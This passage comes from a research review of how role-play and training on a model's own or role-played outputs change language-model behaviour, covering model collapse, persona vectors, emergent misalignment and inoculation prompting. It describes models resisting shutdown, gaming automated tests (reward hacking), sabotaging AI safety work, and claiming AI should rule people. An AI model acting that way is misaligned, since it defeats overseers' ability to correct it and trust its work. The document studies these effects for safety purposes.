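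Σ π(*y*|*x*) ∇ log π(*y*|*x*) = Σ ∇π(*y*|*x*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*|*x*) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, so the probability π cancels. The next step adds up the probabilities before taking the gradient instead of after. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the sum is zero.

This holds for every weight and every prompt, including a prompt that asks for a villain. But the developer has to use the same prompt for sampling and training, and must not select among the answers. Software often gives likely words extra weight when sampling, which already counts as selection. The result also describes only the push at the moment of sampling. If the developer trains on the same answers many times, the model changes and starts to fit the chance features of that batch.

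Any real batch is finite, so some outputs will appear too often or too rarely by chance. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times, never getting a two, and then reweighting the die to match those rolls, after which it will never show a two again. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated retraining as a random walk, in which each round starts where the last one ended. With unlimited samples, the model would not change.

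Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out where such a walk ends in the simplest case, a choice between yes and no. If the probability of a yes starts at *p*, its average over many runs stays at *p*, but every run eventually reaches 0 or 1, and the chance of ending at 0 is 1 − *p*. So if a model refuses an instruction 2 percent of the time, and a developer keeps retraining it on its own answers, it will end up never refusing in 98 runs out of 100 and always refusing in the other two. The drift favours neither refusing nor complying on average, but each run eventually loses one of the two behaviours, usually the rarer one.

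Refusals would take a while to disappear. With 1,000 answers per round, their formula implies that at least 63 percent of runs would still include some after 20 rounds. Practical details can speed up the loss. In *Break Step* (2026), models lost variety much faster when the software reused the same random numbers in every round.

### Three ways to train on a villain

Suppose that a model resists an instruction, such as an order to stop what it is doing, with probability 0.02 in ordinary use and 0.80 when the prompt tells it to play a villain. To keep the sums simple, let one weight control resistance under each prompt, by setting the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Training on an answer that resists then pushes the weight up by 1 − *p*, and training on one that complies pushes it down by *p*. If a share *q* of the training answers resist, the average push is

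*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers from the villain and trains on all of them with the villain prompt in place. Then *q* and *p* are both 0.80, and the pushes cancel because the 800 answers that resist each push up by 0.20 and the 200 that comply each push down by 0.80. If the developer deletes the villain prompt and trains on the same answers as replies to an ordinary user, *q* is still 0.80 but *p* is 0.02. The average push is then 0.78, and it reaches zero only when the model resists ordinary users 80 percent of the time.

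Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's push by its reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses this to write several training methods as a single formula, in which ordinary fine-tuning gives every answer a weight of 1. If the developer rewards resisting with 1 and complying with 0, the average push is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 under the villain prompt. It stays positive until the model always resists.

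| Training | Average push at the start | Resistance ends near, with villain prompt | Resistance ends near, in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain prompt kept, all answers used | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Villain prompt removed, all answers used | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Villain prompt kept, resistance rewarded | 0.16 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary prompt, resistance rewarded | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1 |

The last row shows another way role-play could matter. If a model almost never resists, the developer has almost nothing to reward. Under the villain prompt, the push from the same reward is about eight times as strong because the model already resists often.

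Rewards push a model in a particular direction only when they differ between answers. If every answer earns the same reward, the updates cancel out on average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares several answers to the same question, so a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that in one set of training runs, the share of such groups rose from 26–29 percent in the first 25 steps to 61–70 percent in the last 25.

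Selection doesn't need a numerical score. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that discarding a model's wrong answers and fine-tuning it on the rest approximates reinforcement learning. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people see several of a model's outputs and keep the one they like best. When they choose from a very large number, the new probability of an output *x* is

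new π(*x*) = π(*x*) e^*r*(*x*) / average of e^*r*

where *r*(*x*) measures how much they like it. If they choose between only two, the probability of any output can at most double in a round. That soon adds up. Somebody who looks at two ordinary answers, always keeps one that resists if there is one, and retrains the model each time will take resistance from 2 percent to 4, then 8, and to about 73 percent after six rounds. Somebody who dislikes resistance would remove it by the same method, so the direction comes from whoever is choosing.

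### When the prompt goes missing

Developers sometimes delete the prompt on purpose. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced *context distillation*, which trains a model without a prompt to behave as it did with the prompt. The training minimises

*L*(θ) = *D*(*p*₀(*X*|*C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*))

Here *p*₀(*X*|*C*) is the original model's distribution of texts *X* after the prompt *C*, and *p*_θ(*X*) is the distribution from the model being trained, with weights θ and no prompt. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes that the "teacher" and the "student" start with the same weights, so the difference between their inputs drives the learning. The 2021 paper used a prompt for a helpful assistant, but the same procedure would work with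 a prompt for a villain. The paper suggested that repeating the process might resemble giving the model a "pseudo-identity".

Role-played text could also enter training data by accident. People post a chatbot's villainous speeches online because they are striking, and often leave out the prompts. A developer who later trains on web text will then have a sample selected for striking speeches, without the prompts that produced them.

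The text may still reveal the role. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so if a reply opens with "Kneel, mortal", the model already assigns a high probability to villainous lines and learns little from the rest of the speech. Most of the change from training comes from the opening words, before it is clear who is speaking. If the reply opens in an ordinary voice and turns to resistance in the middle, more of the change comes from the resistance.

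### How a change spreads beyond the trained prompt

In the table, each prompt had its own weight, but real models use largely the same weights for everything they write, so training under one prompt can change behaviour under another.

The model could also have a third weight that affects resistance under both prompts, in addition to the separate weight for each. If the developer keeps the villain prompt and rewards resistance until its probability rises from 80 to 95 percent, the log-odds increase by 1.56. The villain's own weight and the shared weight receive equal updates, so each contributes half of that increase. The shared weight's half also applies in ordinary use, where resistance rises from 2 percent to just over 4 percent, even though nobody trained the model to resist ordinary users. If the developer had instead trained on all the villain's answers, with the prompt kept, the average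 update to the shared weight would also have been zero.

A change could also spread through characters. *R²A* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as depending first on which persona the context calls for and then on how that persona acts. Marks and colleagues discuss the interpretation that fine-tuning works like weighing evidence about which character is speaking, though they consider it somewhat too strong.

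Suppose a model assigns a 1 percent probability to a rebel character, who always resists, and 99 percent to a helper, who ordinarily resists about once in 100 times. Without a villain prompt, an act of resistance is about equally likely to have come from either character, so it raises the rebel's probability from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If the rebel also lies and insults people, the model will then do more of that too. With a villain prompt, the helper would resist about 80 percent of the time because the prompt asks for it, so an act of resistance raises the rebel's probability only to 1.25 percent. A compliant answer lowers it to zero, since the rebel never complies, and the average over all the answers the model would give as the villain is still exactly 1 percent.

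Real training changes a model much less per example than this, but the arithmetic shows why a role frame could matter. The same reasoning underlies *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that requests an unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour generalises less when the instruction is absent. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

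### Human mechanisms as guesses about models

Psychologists' explanations of role effects each suggest something to look for in a model, although none of them carries over intact.

*Producing arguments* has a simple counterpart within a conversation. A model that has just written three paragraphs in favour of higher tuition fees has them in its context when somebody asks whether fees should rise, much as Lena had four good arguments in mind for her side. Its answers should become more favourable to higher fees as it writes more such paragraphs, and return to normal when a researcher deletes them. The act of writing has no effect beyond adding the text to the context, because a model with the same weights gives the same probabilities after a text whether it wrote the text or a researcher pasted it into the same place. Janis and King's speakers changed more than their listeners, but a model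 could show that difference only if something in the context marked the arguments as its own.

*Dissonance* would require some pressure towards consistency. Models tend to continue as they began, and Marks and colleagues note that if somebody starts a model's reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I'm happy to help", the natural continuation is to help. The theory would get more support if a model that had supposedly chosen to write the essay shifted further than one ordered to write it, with the same essay in its context. Even that wouldn't be good evidence of discomfort, because psychologists have written about the effect of choice for decades and a model could reproduce it from their accounts, even though 39 laboratories didn't find it in students. Models also contradict themselves in ways few people would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then immediately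 said the equation was true.

Bem's *self-perception* has a closer counterpart in language models. Marks and colleagues predict what training on an answer will do by asking what sort of character would give it, which is how Bem thought people judge themselves. If the analogy holds, training a model to praise a dull task should make it more enthusiastic when the prompt mentions a payment of $1 than when it mentions $20. It should also change other traits that go with enthusiasm in people. The analogy fails because a person can learn from her own behaviour when she is unsure of her attitudes, whereas a model's own answers, if nobody selects among them, provide no new information on average. The evidence has to come from someone selecting the answers or from training without the prompt that produced them.

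*Rehearsal* resembles reinforcement learning, since Daniel also needed repetition, correction and a good result. *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) compares context distillation to the way people turn knowledge into habit through practice. The comparison would hold if behaviour that a developer rewarded in a role became common outside it, while unrewarded behaviour that was just as frequent did not. Repetition alone can make an action easier for a person, though, whereas a model can play the villain a million times without any change to its weights. Training the model on those performances, with the prompt included, also has no effect on average.

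If playing a character blurs the line between self and character in a model, the most likely cause is that the same weights produce both the Assistant and the character. Marks and colleagues describe a case where the blurring may run the other way: the Assistant's preferences seemed to affect text that a model wrote in the user's voice. To test the shared-weights explanation, a researcher could reward a behaviour in one character, then check whether the Assistant and several other characters change too. People's views of themselves change more when they imagine someone similar to them, so the characters most like the trained one should change most. But this blurring in people seems to come from reworking their own memories, and imagining someone is enough to cause it. Playing a character in a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, and if Shanahan and colleagues are right, the Assistant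 is also a character.

To test for *identification*, a researcher could give a model the same task with and without an appeal to a team and its noble cause. The theory predicts that the appeal would make the model do more than it was asked and keep going when told that nobody is checking. This analogy between people and models is probably the weakest, because the Stanford guards had colleagues beside them and reputations to keep, whereas a model may have only a statement that it belongs to a group. If the model behaves loyally, it may just be writing what loyal characters usually do in stories.

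*Demand characteristics* may affect models as much as volunteers, because a prompt can reveal that it is a test and what the tester expects. Researchers can vary those cues while keeping the task the same. They could also run Orne's check by describing the training to a copy of the model that hasn't had it and seeing whether it gives the same answers as the trained one. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can question a model in a new conversation that contains no trace of the role, whereas Marta remembers the play when a psychologist questions her a month later. But the questions may still look like a test, and a model may have learned in training how AI systems are supposed to answer one.

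## What have experiments found when language models write or train in a role?

In October 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o did much the same task as the students who defended higher tuition fees. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked the model, through ChatGPT, for 600-word essays about Vladimir Putin. They told it that it could freely choose whether to present him as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. They collected 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and, for comparison, 50 about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

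In the same conversation, the researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin by rating his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence another. The model rated Putin much higher after praising him than after writing about statistics (*d* = 2.16), and much lower after criticising him (*d* = 1.80).

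The essay on tuition fees moved students by only *d* = 0.26, but this figure isn't comparable to GPT-4o's. For students, the standard deviation measures how much people disagree with one another. For GPT-4o, it measures how much one model's answers vary when asked again, and if they vary little, even a modest change produces a very large *d*. The 150 conversations are also more like one person answering 150 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like 150 people.

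In a second study, with 900 conversations, half of the prompts offered the same choice as in the first study, and the other half gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations | Model could choose | Model had orders |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for him | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| After an essay on the normal distribution | 0.01 | −0.10 |
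| After an essay against him | −1.08 | −0.91 |

Compared with the essay on statistics, an essay praising Putin raised the ratings by 1.24 when the model could choose and by 0.95 when it was told what to write. An essay criticising him lowered them by 1.09 and 0.81 respectively. So about three-quarters of the shift appeared without a choice.

Lehr and colleagues accept that the larger part may come only from having the essay in the context, since favourable text tends to lead to more of the same. They argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, which they attribute to something that works like a human sense of self. They don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious or feels discomfort.

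### Somebody else's essay

GPT-4o's weights didn't change during these conversations, and the essay was still in its context when it rated Putin, so the study doesn't show carryover.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o had to write the essay itself for its ratings to shift. They repeated the first study three times, and each time GPT-4o wrote some of the essays and the researchers supplied others in the user's message. They ran one version in ChatGPT and another through the API. For the third, they pasted the whole exchange into a single message and labeled who had written what. In every version, the ratings moved toward the essay's position, whoever had written it.

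This is good evidence that reading a favourable essay is enough to shift the model's answers. It doesn't explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study. On choice, they argue more generally that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and that nothing shows this change was different. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and reported new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

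The two prompts differed in more than whether they gave the model a choice. One contained "must" and "I insist", the other mentioned a shortage of essays, and the model could still read these words while it rated Putin. An essay written on demand is weaker evidence of its writer's opinion than one written freely, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could easily reproduce that distinction. Lehr and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that free choice led to better essays. They had another model, Claude 3.5, score all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were, and adjusting for these scores hardly changed the effect of choice.

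GPT-4o may also have learned the effect of choice from psychologists' accounts of it, even though students at 39 laboratories didn't show the effect. Lehr doubts that explanation because, as he told the Harvard Gazette in *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" the way prejudices about groups are. But his team's prompt followed the usual instructions in studies of dissonance.

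At least one model acts out a famous experiment when a prompt names it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several confederates give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant replies. When the prompt described an ordinary group task, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group. When the prompt said the task was a replication of Asch's study, the model followed the group 83 percent of the time. It sometimes gave the right length and then overrode it. When strings of symbols replaced the lines and the prompt still named the experiment, the model followed the group 39 percent of the time.

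Two Llama models, made by Meta, hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named Asch. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, did not show the equally famous sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. So models don't reproduce every textbook effect. Bose did not test essay writing, and Lehr's prompt never mentioned dissonance. A researcher could test whether GPT-4o was imitating the literature by inventing a psychological effect that no textbook describes and seeing whether the model shows it too.

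### Telling a model that it wrote the argument

A model can't remember writing something in an earlier conversation, but researchers can tell it that it did. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used this to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of being told that the model wrote it. They instructed seven models to argue for the wrong answers to 2,052 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model then answered each question normally in a new conversation. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer and asked again.

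When the prompt named no author for the reasoning, the models abandoned the right answer 49 percent of the time on average. Rates ranged from 17.5 percent for the steadiest model to 97 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt said the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, the average rose to 56 percent. The rate rose for all seven models, for example by 18.7 percentage points for a small Qwen model, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 for Gemma 4.

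The argument was identical in both conditions, so the note about its author caused the difference. Models evidently respond to being told that a text is theirs, which gives some support to Lehr and colleagues. But a model could respond this way without a sense of self. According to the note, the model had produced the reasoning "when you were asked the same question", and having reached a different answer before would be a sensible reason to reconsider. The note left out that the model had been instructed to argue for the wrong answer. It was as if someone had handed Lena her old debate speech without reminding her that the organisers had picked her side. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test a note that mentioned the instruction, or one that attributed the argument to another author.

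On average, models changed their answers about as often after writing a short argument as after a long one, 48 percent of the time after one sentence and 50 percent after ten. If producing arguments persuades models the way it seems to persuade people, the longer arguments should have changed more answers. Two of the Qwen models did change their answers about ten percentage points more often after the longer version. GPT-5.1 changed its answers slightly less often, though that drop could be chance.

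A model might also find its own arguments unusually persuasive, even if it isn't told whose they are. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested how often one model could overturn another's verdicts. Claude Opus changed the verdicts of its own model family more often than those of other models, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller and less consistent difference, and in one condition did 19 points worse against itself. These gaps may exaggerate the effect because the comparison is between different judges, and Claude Opus may give way easily to any model, including itself.

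Models newer than GPT-4o still change what they say during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 73 percent of cases after persuasion based on relevant facts, and in 66 percent after appeals to empathy. The models' behaviour only partly matched their stated beliefs. The style of persuasion affected what GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet said they believed, but made little difference to how their behaviour changed. A model's rating of Putin might also be a poor guide to how it would handle a task involving him.

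### Insecure code and bad advice

Training a model in a role can change how it behaves in conversations where the role is absent. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should rule over people. They called this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many kinds *emergent misalignment*.

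One control experiment is especially relevant to roles. The assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user said it was for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed little of the wider misbehaviour. Because the code was the same, the difference must have come from the request, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

The amount of misbehaviour depends on the model and the training data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked three models trained on harmful medical advice 24 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. None had given misaligned answers before the training. Afterwards, 12.6 percent of answers from a medium-sized Qwen model were misaligned, compared with 10 percent from a smaller one and 6 percent from Llama 3.3 70B.

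Betley and colleagues supplied the code themselves, so their experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on conduct that fits a bad character, but not that a model's own performances would change it. The classroom control also fits the persona account, because giving flawed code to a student who asked for it doesn't suggest that the assistant is malicious.

### Finding the character inside the model

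Researchers can look for such a change in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Unlike the weights, these differ from one text to the next. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way of measuring traits in them, which they called *persona vectors*. To find the vector for evil, they have a model answer questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions not to be. They record the activations during the answers and subtract one average from the other:

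*v* = average activation when told to be evil − average activation when told not to be

They can then train the model on something else and see how far its activations have moved in that direction:

shift = (average after training − average before) · *v* / |*v*|

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the instruction to be evil raised the first by 3 and the second by 4 compared with the instruction to be good. Then *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. If training raises the two activations by 1 and 2 when the prompt contains no instruction, the model shifts along *v* by (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.2, which is 44 percent of the distance between the good and evil instructions.

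Chen and colleagues derived a vector for a trait, such as evil, from a model's own role-play. They found that shifts along this vector went with stronger expression of the trait in the model's answers. Because the vector comes from role-play, measuring these shifts comes close to testing whether the player has started to resemble the part. Adding the vector to the activations during training made the model acquire less of the trait, probably because the vector already supplied the trait and the weights could change less to produce it.

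Instructions to be evil may also make a model theatrical, so a model that learned only to write melodrama could move along the same vector. Activation measurements are therefore more convincing when researchers also test behaviour.

### A model that plays Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues studied both writing and training in a role, using models that played people from the past. They wrote 120 false claims that each of 15 characters would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Ten of the characters were historical figures and five were general types from a period. The researchers also wrote false claims on the same topics that each character would have rejected.

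The researchers used a *truth probe* to test whether a model treated a claim as true. The probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For the behavioural tests, they wrote the claim as if the model had said it, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

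Two kinds of training taught models to play the characters. The lighter kind used 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. The other, Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer a DeepSeek model's answers to its own out-of-character replies, then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the model trained on harmful medical advice for comparison.

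| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lighter training, the models identified themselves as the right character 98 percent of the time, but their activations still marked the character's false beliefs as false. When challenged, a model often withdrew the false claim while continuing to speak as the character. The model trained on bad medical advice changed more than the character models, even one given the same amount of training.

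However, the comparison doesn't show how playing Darwin affects a model once it stops. The researchers left the prompt naming the character in place during these tests, so they measured the model while it was still playing the role. They also used different claims for the two groups, and Darwin's beliefs about the aether have little in common with denying historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly detect how plausible a sentence sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

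Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that bad advice reshapes a model's outlook, while character training only selects a character the model already contains. But the role frame may also have protected the Darwin models, because their training included a prompt that identified Darwin as a character, while the harmful medical advice appeared as an ordinary assistant's answer. Training a model on harmful advice from a named quack doctor would help to separate these explanations.

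Training a model on the answers of an explicitly bad character can also change how it behaves on other subjects. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers by an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character, all within one subject. The models showed the same traits when they gave advice on other subjects, including health, careers and car maintenance. Evil spread less strongly than sycophancy or hallucination. Earlier safety training may have suppressed evil more than the other traits, though the weaker effect could also come from how the researchers scored each trait.

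### Asking for the bad behaviour

The classroom control suggests that inoculation prompting should help developers who have to train on bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, placing "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. For all three sets, these models were much less misaligned when tested without the sentence than models trained on the same examples without it.

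The inoculated models still showed the narrow habit that the examples taught, even without the sentence. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, still wrote insecure code. So the training had changed what the models did in ordinary use, and its effects were not all confined to prompts containing the sentence.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompt described evil in general rather than bad code. That fits how training works, because the prompt already makes bad behaviour likely but doesn't specify which security holes to leave. The comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play also predicts less misalignment, but it explains less clearly why a child who had learned only to act would keep doing the specific thing she did on stage.

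In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that the method reduced other unwanted behaviour too when they tested models with neutral prompts. They choose a prompt by checking how strongly it produces the behaviour before training, so they must already know what they want to prevent and be able to measure it. The method fails when the model doesn't follow the instruction, as happened with one early Qwen model.

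In two of their settings, preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training continues. Wichers and colleagues think that enough training may override the model's original understanding of the prompt. They also found that, after inoculated training on examples of cheating, a Qwen 2.5 model cheated more than an uninoculated one when explicitly asked to. The model may only have become better at following instructions, rather than developing a worse disposition, but this could still be a problem for developers whose users might ask it to cheat.

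### Training on the model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the bad behaviour came from text that somebody else supplied. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, instead used reinforcement learning, so their model trained on its own attempts at programming tasks. Some tasks had loopholes that let the model earn full marks by tricking the automatic tests instead of writing a working program, which developers call *reward hacking*. As the model learned to reward hack, it also began to misbehave in other situations, including by sabotaging work on AI safety.

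MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This extends the result about insecure code to answers the model wrote itself, and suggests that the wording of the request matters more than who wrote the text.

The experiment is not quite a test of role-play, because the prompt gave the model permission without asking it to be someone else. The rewards also caused much of the change, since training on all of the model's answers under the same prompt, whatever their reward, would on average have left it unchanged.

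Researchers could test whether the earlier arithmetic about the villain prompt holds for a real model by having a model play an AI that resists being shut down. They would train one copy on those performances with the role frame and another without it, then test both as ordinary assistants. None of the experiments above did all of this.

### When the frame leaks

A model can look safer than it is when it is tested without the inoculation prompt and on only a few neutral questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models misbehaved again under some new prompts, including harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The experiment also included the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code for comparison.

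This is some evidence against the idea that the model understood it was only playing a part. We wouldn't expect a child who played a bully in a school play to start bullying when a teacher asks her to be honest. But the honest and evil prompts both begin "You are a" and end with "assistant", so the model may have tied its bad behaviour to that form of prompt as much as to the word "evil".

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It compared a model's activations just before it answered under different prompts. The prompts that brought back more bad behaviour put the model in a state closer to the one it had been in during inoculated training. This similarity predicted how much bad behaviour returned better than similarity in the prompts' wording did, so the shared wording is at most part of the reason. The finding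 is a correlation, so it doesn't show that moving the model out of that state would stop the behaviour.

Developers could try to make the frame more distinctive by using an invented word, which should be less likely than "evil" to turn up by accident. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model such a word for a quarantined setting, then used it in the prompts while they trained the model on risky advice. But after that training, all three cues in one test, each resembling the training prompts, raised misalignment. The training had given the cues this effect, because they had made no difference beforehand, when the model gave misaligned answers 0 percent of the time on the training topic and 2 percent on others.

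Prompts that denied the model was in quarantine often brought the bad behaviour back as well, and so did ordinary English synonyms for the invented word. These effects varied widely in strength between training runs, so a developer who tested one copy of a model could easily miss the bad behaviour in another.
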